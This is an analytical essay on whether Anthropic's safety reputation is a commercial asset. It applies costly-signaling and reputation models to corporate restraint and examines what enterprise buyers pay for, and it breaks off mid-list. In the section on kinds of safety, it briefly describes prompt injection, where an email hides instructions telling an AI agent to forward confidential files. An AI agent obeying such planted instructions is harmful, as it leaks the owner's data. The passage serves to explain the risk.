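# Safety Reputation as a Commercial Asset: Enterprise Sales, Researcher Recruitment and What Restraint Proves

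## The claim that a safety reputation pays for itself

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude language models. Its leaders say they put safety first, and many customers, staff and members of the public believe it takes unusual care to prevent harm from its AI. This safety reputation comes partly from acts of restraint, in which Anthropic turned down revenue, delayed a product or limited its use for stated safety reasons. Supporters cite these acts as proof that Anthropic gives up money for safety. Other people, at times including Anthropic's own executives, cite much the same record as proof that safety is profitable. If it is, the apparent sacrifices may have been investments, and a company that cared only about money might have made them too.

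Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of why AI models produce the outputs they do, has been used as evidence both that safety work costs the company money and that it helps the business. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation from early 2025, the host remarked that a cynic would call the company's mission "all marketing" and asked for examples to the contrary. Amodei, the chief executive, replied that Anthropic had paid for an interpretability team from the start, although the work had no commercial value for about four years. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, a Fortune magazine profile from that December (Kahn, 2025), listed interpretability among the things that businesses care about too. Both descriptions can be true, since a company can fund research at a loss and profit from it later, but the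 profit doesn't show whether the founders expected it when they hired the team.

Amodei's other main example was Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic thereby arguably gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates that model to the spring of 2022 and says the company chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". But he told this story three years later, to an influential audience, in reply to a question about marketing, and by then the lost sales of 2022 were helping the company's reputation.

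### Anthropic and its business

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part. The founders set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

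Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which build Claude into their own software or give it to their staff for work such as programming. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, put the business share at 80% in June 2026 and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. Kahn reported that the company would end 2025 earning at a rate of nearly $10 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it took in $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum ever for a company going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

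Before that sale Anthropic had to file an S-1, which describes a company's business, finances, ownership and risks to the US securities regulator and investors. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on October 26. The S-1 includes a passage on business customers, and it is a more careful source than an interview because US law makes a company liable for material misstatements in it. But it is also written for investors, who may not like to hear about forgone revenue. After a close reading, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. An executive talking to possible recruits has the opposite temptation, so the audience matters whenever the company describes its sacrifices.

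### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic itself, not just its critics, has claimed that safety sells. Dario Amodei told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that would appeal to large firms, because "Businesses value trust and reliability". Fortune (2026) later attributed to him the view that the safety-first position had assured corporate buyers that Claude was less risky than its competitors. Journalists had picked up the idea even earlier. The full title of TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic* describes a company betting that safety can be "a Winning Strategy".

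Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave the fullest version of the reasoning in a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) published. She said that businesses are averse to risk and do not want a model that makes things up or produces harmful answers, so "it's actually really good for business to be safe". Her brother told Kahn that companies that serve consumers tend to earn money from advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive, whereas selling to firms brings the seller's incentives closer to safety. This second argument has little to do with reputation, because it would also hold for an unknown company that sold to the same customers.

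Beyond the commercial benefit to itself, Anthropic wants to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety instead of cutting corners to keep up with one another. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists starting this race as a company value and adds that "the market agrees". A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wanted to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". In 2023, the company had suggested that other developers would have a reason to invest in safety research if it also made models more valuable to their users.

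Dario Amodei cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence that rivals respond. The policy describes the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models grow more capable, and other companies issued similar policies within months of its publication. This lends the idea some support, but publishing a policy requires little sacrifice by itself, and the episode doesn't show whether those companies would also follow Anthropic in giving up sales.

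The race to the top is in tension with using restraint as proof of good faith. Developers who care about revenue will copy Anthropic's caution if it wins customers and ignore it if it loses them. Anthropic therefore needs competitors to believe that caution is profitable, while its supporters want everyone else to believe that it has cost the company a lot. Both beliefs can be true, since some measures may be profitable and others not, and a measure may lose money for a year and earn it back later. But a refusal counts less as a sacrifice the more it helps attract customers.

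### Three theses

People who say that Anthropic's safety reputation pays for itself may mean any of three things, and they often run them together:

- The revenue thesis: a safety reputation brings in customers, or persuades them to pay more.
- The hiring thesis: a safety reputation makes recruitment cheaper, because some researchers will take less money, or turn down better offers, to work for a company they believe to be careful.
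- The motive thesis: since restraint earns money in these ways, it tells outsiders nothing about whether the company cares about safety.

The revenue and hiring theses are both plausible claims about markets. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers the commercial reasons for AI companies to do safety research, and suggests that a better reputation would probably help a company attract customers and talent. It cites surveys in which most respondents worried about AI and favored safety efforts, but these surveys measured opinions rather than purchases. On hiring, Kahn reported that Anthropic's mission had made it easier to keep staff while Meta was reportedly offering experienced researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

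Anthropic's commercial success does not settle the revenue thesis either, because it has other possible causes. Kahn called safety a persuasive selling point, but he wrote in the same article that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did better than rivals at tasks such as coding. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead mostly to its early focus on business customers.

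The motive thesis does not follow from the other two, and to see why it helps to define two kinds of company. A sincere company values safety for its own sake and would pay something for it. An insincere company values safety only for the money it brings. An insincere company need not be reckless or even dishonest, and it will buy a great deal of safety wherever customers reward it. A sincere company, for its part, may be very fond of profit. Their behavior differs only where a precaution costs more than it returns: there the sincere company will sometimes take the precaution anyway, and the insincere company will not. (A firm with more than 5,000 employees has no single mind, so "values" here means whatever guides the people who make its decisions.)

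Suppose a company turns down a contract worth $100 million in profit, and the reputation it gains brings in $30 million from other customers and cheaper hiring. The revenue and hiring theses are both true of this company. But an insincere company would have signed the contract, so the refusal is still evidence of sincerity. To establish the motive thesis, a critic has to show that the company could have expected, at the time, a return that covered the full cost of the particular act. A return it could not have foreseen does not count, because it could not have motivated the decision. The critic also has to show that an insincere company could have earned the same reputation by the same act, which would be impossible if customers and recruits had other ways of detecting its insincerity. Economists study this problem with models of costly signals, which are acts that reveal a hidden quality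 because those who lack it would not find them worth the cost.

Even if a critic showed all of this, it would follow only that restraint is not evidence of Anthropic's motives either way, since sincere companies take profitable precautions too. Other evidence would have to settle the question. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* points to the few days in November 2023 when OpenAI had dismissed Altman. OpenAI's board offered Dario Amodei the post of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach reads this as the greatest sacrifice Amodei could have made to signal his credibility. These were large things to refuse, but a founder who preferred running his own company, and expected it to grow, could have made the same choice.

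### Safety-washing, and why motive matters

Critics make a hostile version of this argument when they accuse a company of safety-washing, a term modeled on "greenwashing" that means talking about safety as marketing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a similar accusation when Anthropic amended a core principle of its safety policy. The institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports her view that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and focused on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm from present-day chatbots, such as ordinary errors.

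Khlaaf's complaint is largely about conduct, that the precautions do not protect people well enough, while the cynic at the Council on Foreign Relations was talking about motive. Sincerity does not guarantee good precautions, and an insincere company may still choose good ones because its customers insist on them.

Kahn recounts that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it exaggerated the dangers of AI to win support for rules that it was best placed to follow. Khlaaf, by contrast, thought Anthropic did too little about the danger, but both saw a commercial interest behind its behavior. By Sacks's account, Anthropic would benefit through the law, whether or not customers or recruits cared about safety. Delaney and colleagues also count regulation among the commercial reasons for safety research, along with usefulness. For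 example, developers first devised training on human ratings as a safety measure, and it turned out to make chatbots more helpful.

A company's motives matter even while it behaves well, because outsiders have to predict how it will behave once safety and profit diverge. Daniela Amodei thinks that has now happened. She said at Stanford that the two were fully in alignment until recently, but that models now improve so quickly that Anthropic sometimes needs more time to understand the risks than its customers want to give it. Her example was the decision to withhold Mythos, a new class of model, from general release because it could be used in cyberattacks. Customers wanted it, and telling them to wait was "uncomfortable".

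Anthropic's ownership structure makes its founders' motives matter more than they would elsewhere. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by a company of the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, while a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Ordinary investors therefore have little power either to stop the founders from giving up revenue for safety or to make them do it.

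Regulators need to judge a company's motives to decide how far to rely on its voluntary commitments and how much to discount its advice on new laws. Regulation would still be necessary if the company were sincere. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow the development of advanced AI on its own and wants most measures to slow it to apply to the whole industry. A sincere company could also take that position.

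The question is more personal for staff. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people worried about AI risk, and that some prominent figures in that community have since broken with the company. Employees who join for the mission and turn out to be mistaken about it will have spent years helping to build a technology they consider dangerous.

Donors who support safety research do not want to fund work that companies would do anyway. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Almost two thirds concerned better human feedback or interpretability. None covered the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and only one covered building deliberately flawed models so that researchers can test remedies on them. Delaney and colleagues saw little commercial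 reason for companies to do much more in either area. They left the companies' values out of the analysis, partly because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of research and partly because they thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes rose. A donor who believes the companies are insincere should therefore expect the gaps to remain and fund the missing work. If a company is sincere, it may fill some of the gaps without outside funding, and the donor's money would do more good elsewhere.

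## When giving up revenue is evidence of sincerity

The best-known model of a costly signal comes from Spence's (1973) *Job Market Signaling* and is about hiring. An employer has to set a wage before finding out how productive an applicant is. Applicants can say they are good workers, but bad workers would say so too. Spence asked whether education could help the employer tell good workers from bad ones even if it taught nothing useful for the job.

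In Spence's example, one group of workers produces goods worth 1 and another produces goods worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as fees. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would be left with 2 − *y\** if they studied, so they prefer to earn 1 without studying if *y\** is above 1. More productive workers would be left with 2 − *y\**/2, so they study if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore leads only the more productive workers to study. If it is 1.5, for example, studying would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25. The employer's expectation that only the more productive workers will study is then correct, so the employer has no reason to change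 the wages.

Education works as a signal here because it is easier for people who have the hidden quality. If it were equally hard for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however hard it was. Likewise, giving up a large sum is evidence of a company's sincerity only if an insincere company would have found it harder to do.

A signal can also fail when the reward is high enough that everyone sends it. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and that the employer takes a lack of education as proof of low productivity. Everyone will then meet any requirement below 0.5 units of education, so the employer can't use education to tell which workers are more productive. Spence added that if education raised productivity by a lot relative to its cost, everyone might invest in it and it might stop working as a signal. Education can also fail as a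 signal if the right amount isn't available. If people can buy only one unit or three, one unit costs too little to deter the less productive workers, and three cost the more productive workers more than they gain in wages.

Spence's job applicants study because it raises their wages, and they need not intend it as a signal. A company that turns down a contract out of conscience likewise gives outsiders information about itself, whether or not it means to.

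### Costs, gains and the value of safety

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that is considering an act of restraint, such as refusing a contract. Three quantities matter:

- C is the profit the company expects to lose by refusing.
- B is the commercial gain it expects from being thought safe as a result.
- V is what a sincere company would pay for the safety itself.

An insincere company refuses the contract when B is at least C. A sincere company refuses when B + V is at least C. In Spence's terms, V makes restraint cheaper for the sincere company, as talent makes education cheaper for the productive worker. The two kinds of company behave differently only when

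C − V ≤ B < C.

Suppose C is $100 million and V is $70 million. Restraint then separates the two companies if B is at least $30 million but less than $100 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, one value of B inside this range, one below it and one above it.

| Expected gain (B) | Insincere company's net result from refusing | Sincere company's net result, counting V | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
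| 130 | +30 | +100 | Both |
| 60 | −40 | +30 | Only the sincere company |
| 20 | −80 | −10 | Neither |

When B is 20, even the sincere company signs the contract, so an observer should not take every signature as proof of bad faith.

Sincerity is also a matter of degree, and the headline cost of a refusal is a poor measure of it. Restraint shows that the value a company places on safety (V) is at least C − B, the part of the cost it did not expect to recover. A company that refuses when C is $100 million and B is $60 million must value the safety at $40 million or more. If B is $95 million, the same refusal shows only that the company values the safety at $5 million or more, which is compatible with caring very little.

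A company can't always give up the right amount of revenue to show its sincerity, because that depends on which contracts customers offer. Spence's job applicants had a similar problem when education came only in large units. If several years pass without a contract that a sincere company would refuse and an insincere one would accept, the two will have the same record.

### What counts as a commercial gain

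B includes the losses a refusal avoids as well as the new customers it attracts. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, distinguished companies that give something up to increase profit, companies that do so from altruism, and companies that do so because activists threaten them. A company that gives way to a threat may look generous when it is only avoiding a larger loss. Suppose a refusal costs 100, attracts customers worth 40, and prevents a public campaign that would have cost the company 70. B is then 110, so even an insincere company would refuse. An observer who counted only the new customers would put B at 40 and wrongly take the refusal as proof of sincerity.

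*Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Benabou and Tirole, 2010) contrasts three understandings of corporate social responsibility. In one, a responsible company gives up profit now to earn more later. That later profit belongs in B, and an insincere company with enough patience would do the same.

A company may also do good on behalf of its stakeholders. Customers may pay a higher price, or employees accept a lower wage, because they want the company to behave well. They then make the real sacrifice, and the company recovers its costs from them. If Anthropic's researchers took less pay because the company turned down harmful work, the refusals would be evidence first of the researchers' values and only then of the company's.

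The remaining kind is insider-initiated philanthropy, in which the people who run the company spend its money on causes they favor. This is the only kind that requires the company to have a V of its own. Even then, the insiders may be spending mostly other people's money. A chief executive who owns 2% of a company bears about $2 million of a $100 million loss, so a loss that looks enormous for the company may be modest for the person who decided to accept it.

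*The economics and politics of corporate social performance* (2009), from the business school TIAS, summarizes a related distinction that Baron later drew with Maretno Harjoto and Hoje Jo. They used "social performance" for activities that go beyond the law and provide a public benefit or redistribute wealth, whatever the motive, and reserved "social responsibility" for those that involve a moral duty. Their statistical work, on ratings from 1996 to 2004, measured performance. Restraint is also a kind of social performance, and outsiders have to infer the motive from its costs and gains.

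### What an observer can conclude

Outsiders rarely know B, and may not even know whether it was larger than C. But they can still learn something from restraint if they have a rough idea of the odds.

Suppose 100 companies each face the decision above, and half of them are sincere. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that B is at least C, in which case every company refuses the contract, and a 60% chance that B lies in the separating range, in which case only the sincere companies refuse. On average, all 50 sincere companies and 20 of the 50 insincere ones refuse. An observer who sees a company refuse should therefore raise the probability that it is sincere from 50% to 50/70, or about 71%.

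This gain in confidence is real but limited, and its size depends heavily on how likely restraint is to pay for itself. If the chance that B is at least C were 10%, the observer would end up 91% confident. If it were 80%, the observer would be only 56% confident. Sales and hiring data are useful for judging motives because they help to narrow the estimate of this chance.

The observer's initial belief matters as much. Under the original assumptions, a refusal multiplies the odds of sincerity by 2.5. An observer who initially gave the company a 10% chance of being sincere should move to 22%, and one who gave it 90% should move to 96%. The two can agree on every fact about the refusal and reason correctly, yet still disagree widely about whether the company is sincere.

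The calculation also assumed that a sincere company always refuses. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B is too low for even a sincere company to refuse, a 40% chance that it is in the separating range and a 40% chance that it is at least C. Then 40 of the 50 sincere companies refuse, as do 20 of the 50 insincere ones, so an observer who sees a refusal should be 67% confident that the company is sincere. Of the 40 companies that sign, 10 are sincere, so signing lowers the chance that a company is sincere from 50% to 25%.

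A long list of refusals can be weaker evidence than it looks, because the uncertainty about each one is largely shared. Whether business customers reward a reputation for safety is mostly a single fact about the market, and it affects each refusal in much the same way. If the uncertainties were independent, two refusals would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 86%. If B exceeded C in both cases or in neither, the second refusal would add nothing and the estimate would stay at 71%.

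B and C are what the company expected when it decided, so unforeseen gains and losses do not change the strength of the evidence. If the company expected $130 million and earned $20 million, it lost $80 million on the decision, but an insincere company with the same forecast would have lost the same amount. For Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022, the relevant figures are what its leaders expected an early chatbot to earn at the time, when ChatGPT had not yet shown how popular one could be. Plans and forecasts from that period are the best evidence of those expectations.

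### How beliefs change the reward

So far B has been a fixed number. In practice, B depends on what customers and recruits take restraint to mean, and they may change their minds once they notice that restraint is profitable.

Suppose a company gains 130 if observers are certain it is sincere, nothing if they are certain it is not, and 65 if they think the chance is 50%. Refusing the contract still costs 100, half of companies are sincere, and observers treat signing as proof of insincerity. In the stable outcome, all the sincere companies and three in ten of the insincere ones refuse. Observers who see a refusal are then 77% confident that the company is sincere, and 77% of 130 is just enough to cover the cost of 100. If every insincere company refused, observers would be only 50% confident after a refusal, and the insincere companies would do better to sign because refusing would earn them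 only 65. If none of them refused, observers would take a refusal as proof of sincerity, and the insincere companies would all want to refuse because doing so would earn them 130.

If observers' certainty that a company is sincere were worth 200 or more to it, every insincere company would refuse, because even a 50% belief in its sincerity would cover the cost. Observers would then learn nothing from a refusal, just as the employer learns nothing from a degree when all its staff are graduates. Such acts therefore become weaker evidence of sincerity as the market reward for appearing sincere grows.

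This happens only if people are paying for what the act suggests about the company. A customer who wants a model with a certain safeguard will pay for it whatever the seller's reasons, so B does not fall when people doubt the seller's motives.

Rosenstock (2023) applied signaling theory to AI developers in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*. "Beneficence signaling" covers all the ways developers can express that their technology, and the way they build it, will benefit society. Developers can signal through statements of principle, agreements to let outsiders audit them, and anything else they visibly do or decline to do. Different audiences can read the same act differently. For example, business customers might take a refusal as a sign of reliability, and recruits as a sign of conscience.

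Rosenstock asked whether an outsider can distinguish two developers who profess the same ethical commitments when only one of them means it, and answered, "The short answer is we can't". If nothing inside or outside a company holds it to its stated principles, they may be useless for predicting what it will do, even if the people who drafted them honestly described their intentions.

Rosenstock recommended looking for signals that are hard to fake. For example, gazelles leap high when they see a predator, and a slow gazelle can't do this convincingly. Bright colors warn predators that a frog is poisonous, but they also protect harmless frogs that have them. A signal that can be faked can still be useful if it requires a sacrifice that honest senders can bear. In the contract example, a sincere company can afford to refuse as long as C is no more than B + V.

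Rosenstock also warned that rewarding a signal makes it less reliable, as when British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. An AI company could similarly look for refusals that attract a lot of publicity but cost very little. Companies can also mislead people without lying, by stressing the measures on which a product does well and leaving out the others. For example, a company can announce the contracts it turned down without mentioning similar ones it accepted.

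Some signals require no sacrifice at first. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has studied how governments can show their intentions on AI. It describes credible signals as pledges or commitments that would make the sender suffer politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. A company's safety policy can work this way. But an insincere company can publish one too, and will keep to it as long as breaking it would do the company more harm than good, so what the policy shows about sincerity depends on what happens over time.

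### Small and large temptations

Spence deliberately left reputation out of his model, which is about job applicants who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. An AI company sells to the same customers year after year, so it has a reputation to lose.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined when a company will keep promises that no court can enforce. They assumed that managers maximize wealth and "place no value on honesty per se", so the companies in their model are insincere by definition. Each company promises a high-quality product, and customers can't check the quality until after they buy it. If a company cheats, every customer hears about it and never trusts its promises again.

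Even this punishment is not always enough. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, the company earns nothing extra from honest sales, so it loses nothing by giving them up and will cheat. Customers who foresee this will pay only for the lowest quality. The company will stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost that the discounted value of future profits exceeds what it could make by cheating once. Klein and Leffler found the idea in Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewelers earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

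Applied to safety, the extra profit is the safety premium, and cheating means taking business that would destroy the company's reputation for care. Let the premium be worth 10 a year, and let the company value each year's income at 0.9 times the income of the year before. This number, the discount factor, reflects both impatience and the risk that the premium won't last. The future premium is then worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to

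10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 90 to a company. An insincere company will turn down a one-off gain of 80 to protect that reputation, but will accept one of 200. A sincere company that would also pay 70 for safety itself will turn down any gain up to 160. The two companies therefore behave differently only when the gain is more than 90 and no more than 160, which is the separating condition again, with B equal to 90. Both would accept a gain of 200, because it exceeds even the sincere company's limit.

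If all the temptations so far have been below 90, the sincere and the insincere company will have identical records, however many times each has said no. An observer can conclude that the company is patient enough to protect its reputation, since a reckless or short-sighted company would have given in, but not whether it would resist 200.

What counts as a large temptation depends on the company's prospects. If the premium grew to 30 a year, the future would be worth 270 and the insincere company would resist 200 as well. Refusing a sum that would tempt a small start-up may be routine for a company with billions in future sales to protect. If the discount factor fell to 0.8, because the company expected to fail or thought customers would soon stop caring, the original premium would be worth only 40, and the company would give in to 80. Even with the original discount factor, it would give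 in to 80 if there were an even chance that nobody would find out, since the expected loss would be 45. Klein and Leffler noted that when customers share information less than perfectly, the gain from cheating rises and it takes a higher price to keep a company honest.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed how far a company can imitate another kind of company when observers are unsure which kind it is. They adapted a puzzle about a chain store that faces a potential competitor in each of a series of markets. If a competitor enters, the store can give way or start a price war that hurts them both. In the last market, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it gives way. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the second-last market wouldn't deter anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. A fully rational store therefore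 never fights, and competitors always enter.

Kreps and Wilson then supposed that competitors see a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. This gives an ordinary store a reason to pretend that it does. In their example, a competitor gains 0.5 if the store gives way and loses 0.5 if it fights. A chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep competitors out while more than ten markets remain, because they know that even an ordinary store would fight to protect its image.

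If competitors initially see a 10% chance that the store enjoys fighting, they stay out until three markets are left. An ordinary store that faces entry at that point fights one time in three, so a competitor who sees it fight should raise that probability to 25%. A fight much earlier in the series would have left it at 10%, because both kinds of store would certainly have fought. Observers begin to learn which kind of store they face only when too few markets remain for an ordinary store to always find fighting worthwhile.

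Kreps and Wilson mentioned reputations for benevolence, and companies' good names for their products, as other uses for their approach. If their model is applied to AI, a sincere company takes the place of the store that enjoys fighting, and an insincere one imitates its caution. An AI company has no known last market, but it could reach a similar position if it got so far ahead that its customers had nowhere else to go, or if it expected one opportunity to be worth more than all its later sales. Good behavior before that point would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards. The imitation can continue even when every observer knows that the company is insincere, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

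Milgrom and Roberts concluded in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) that a price war can be rational even if it is "costly when viewed in isolation", because of the reputation it brings. A company's supporters view its sacrifices in isolation when they count the revenue it lost but not the future business it protected.

None of these models can show how likely a particular company is to be sincere in the first place. Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get almost any result by choosing the right kind of initial uncertainty. The models are more useful for identifying when sincere and insincere companies would act differently.

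Giving up revenue is evidence of sincerity when the temptation is very large, or when the company expected nobody to hear about the sacrifice. If a company quietly refuses a contract worth 50 and expects no reputational benefit, B is zero, and only a company that values the safety at 50 or more would refuse. If it had announced the same refusal to its customers, it could have been protecting a premium worth 90. Internal records that surface years later in a lawsuit may therefore reveal more about a company's motives than a much larger sacrifice announced at the time.

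## What business customers mean by a safe AI model

How much a company can expect to earn from restraint (B) depends on whether customers value the kind of safety that restraint provides. A bank that asks for a safe model may mean one that keeps its clients' records private, while a researcher who worries about AI may mean one that can't help anybody build a biological weapon. Anthropic can advertise both as safety, but the bank has a much stronger reason to pay for privacy.

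### How a company buys a model

Large companies usually investigate an AI vendor before they sign a contract. A typical purchase involves a security review, an agreement on data handling, legal and compliance checks, a trial and a negotiation over terms, though the order varies and the steps overlap.

In the security review, the buyer's specialists ask how the vendor protects its systems and who can access them. The vendor's wider reputation can matter here, or earlier, when the buyer draws up a shortlist. Anthropic's customer information sheet *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI* quotes Don Permezel of nCino, which makes software for banks. He recalled that one of nCino's first questions about each provider was about its policy on trust and security, and that Anthropic seemed to be ahead of the competition.

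Concerns about data handling can stop a purchase. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), entrusting data to another vendor is a lot of work for companies because they have to tell all their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Buyers can also get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose cloud services many already use. They may then be relying on the cloud company's reputation as much as on Anthropic's.

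Lawyers and compliance staff check whether the planned use would break any rules. Many regulated companies must limit who sees certain material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. A vendor's good reputation doesn't help much here, because if a law firm isn't allowed to let outsiders read a client's file, it can't make an exception for a vendor it admires.

In a trial, the buyer tests the model on the kind of work the buyer does. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, evaluated several models that write code. Its product manager Kevin Chu said Claude stood out for its ability to limit "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors", and that it consistently wrote accurate code. A trial like this could win the sale for an unknown vendor, because the buyer can see the results for itself.

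But trials usually miss rare failures. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing it. To judge the risk of such failures, the buyer has to rely on the vendor's record and whatever it can learn about how the vendor works.

The contract settles the price, the liability for failures and the treatment of data. When Anthropic consulted large banks, the issues included who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what data automated review could access, and when a person could look at it. Once the vendor has promised these things in writing, the buyer has less need to trust it. Reputation matters more for what the contract leaves open, such as how the vendor will set prices and priorities a few years later. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from Forrester, a firm that advises technology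 buyers, predicted that a stock market listing would sharpen the conflict between investors' demand for financial progress and customers' concern with costs and trust.

A safety record is therefore most likely to change the outcome when the buyer draws up a shortlist, or at the end if two vendors have passed every check and done about equally well in the trial. It is unlikely to make up for failing to meet the buyer's rules on data.

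### Four kinds of safety

Buyers have different reasons to pay for different kinds of safety, depending on who would suffer from a failure.

| Kind of safety | Example of a failure | Who bears most of the harm | Buyer's reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security | An outsider reads a bank's client records | The buyer and its clients | Strong |
| Reliable and predictable behavior | A chatbot invents a refund policy | The buyer and its clients | Strong |
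| Resistance to misuse and manipulation | An attacker takes control of an AI agent, or a criminal uses a model to write malware | The buyer if the target is its own systems, otherwise strangers | Mixed |
| Restraint about catastrophic risk | A model helps someone start a pandemic | The public | Weak |

A leak or a bad answer may hurt the buyer's clients more than the buyer itself. But the clients will blame the buyer, and they can sue, complain to a regulator or leave. The buyer therefore has good commercial reasons to protect them too.

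Misuse is harder to classify. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files. The company will gladly pay for a model that resists this kind of attack, which is called prompt injection. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a criminal attack a hospital, because the harm would fall on someone else.

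Catastrophic risk is an extreme case of harm that falls mostly on people other than the buyer. A pandemic would hurt the buyer too, but the buyer's share of the loss would be tiny. Its choice of vendor would also hardly change the odds of a pandemic, because other customers could still use a careless vendor even if this buyer paid extra for a careful one.

Restraint about catastrophic risk can still win customers indirectly. A buyer can't easily see how well Anthropic protects data, but it may read that the company withheld a dangerous model and conclude that it is probably careful about everything. This is a sensible guess if the two kinds of care usually go together, but a company could have an excellent team working on biological weapons risk and a mediocre one working on password security. The guess also becomes less useful as buyers find better ways to directly check the things they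 care about.

### Why the market underprices third-party harm

Third-party harm falls on people who are neither seller nor buyer. Economists call it a negative externality and expect markets to produce too much of it, because the people harmed have no part in setting the price.

Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $10 million a year and prevents an average of $100 million in harm, of which $2 million would fall on its customers. Together the customers would pay at most $2 million for the safeguard, so an insincere company would leave it out, even though the benefit is ten times the cost. A sincere company would install it only if it valued protecting everyone else at $8 million or more.

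Even the $2 million may be hard to collect. If the safeguard makes an attack on any company less likely, each customer benefits whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

Courts can correct some of this by making companies compensate their victims, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A company worth $200 billion can lose at most $200 billion, so even if courts worked perfectly, it would count the risk as only $20 million a year.

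The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organizations, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Buyers suffer much of the harm from ordinary malfunctions, such as unreliable answers. But malfunctions also include loss of human control over AI, which could hurt anyone. Malicious use, such as scams and cyberattacks, and systemic risks, such as effects on the labor market, also threaten many people who have never bought anything from an AI company.

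Bengio and colleagues also observed that misuse, malfunctions and disruption can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. Companies therefore have some commercial reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. But if a scandal at one company makes people distrust AI in general, its competitors lose sales too. A company with a third of the market might bear only about a third of the loss it causes the industry, so it would take fewer precautions than would be best even for the industry.

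Customers also can't put a price on a risk that nobody can estimate. Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Buyers face a similar problem, because a vendor can show them a lower error rate on their own documents but has no comparable way to show that it has made a pandemic less likely.

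### When a profit-seeking provider invests in safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how far customers' self-interest can push an AI company to invest in safety. One provider sells access to a language model to at least two competing firms, which use it to serve consumers. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

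The players act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting more data for safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much to add to the model's safety with data of its own.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and consumer demand determines the prices.

Everyone maximizes profit:

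- The provider earns the access fees, minus the cost of running the model and its own safety investment.
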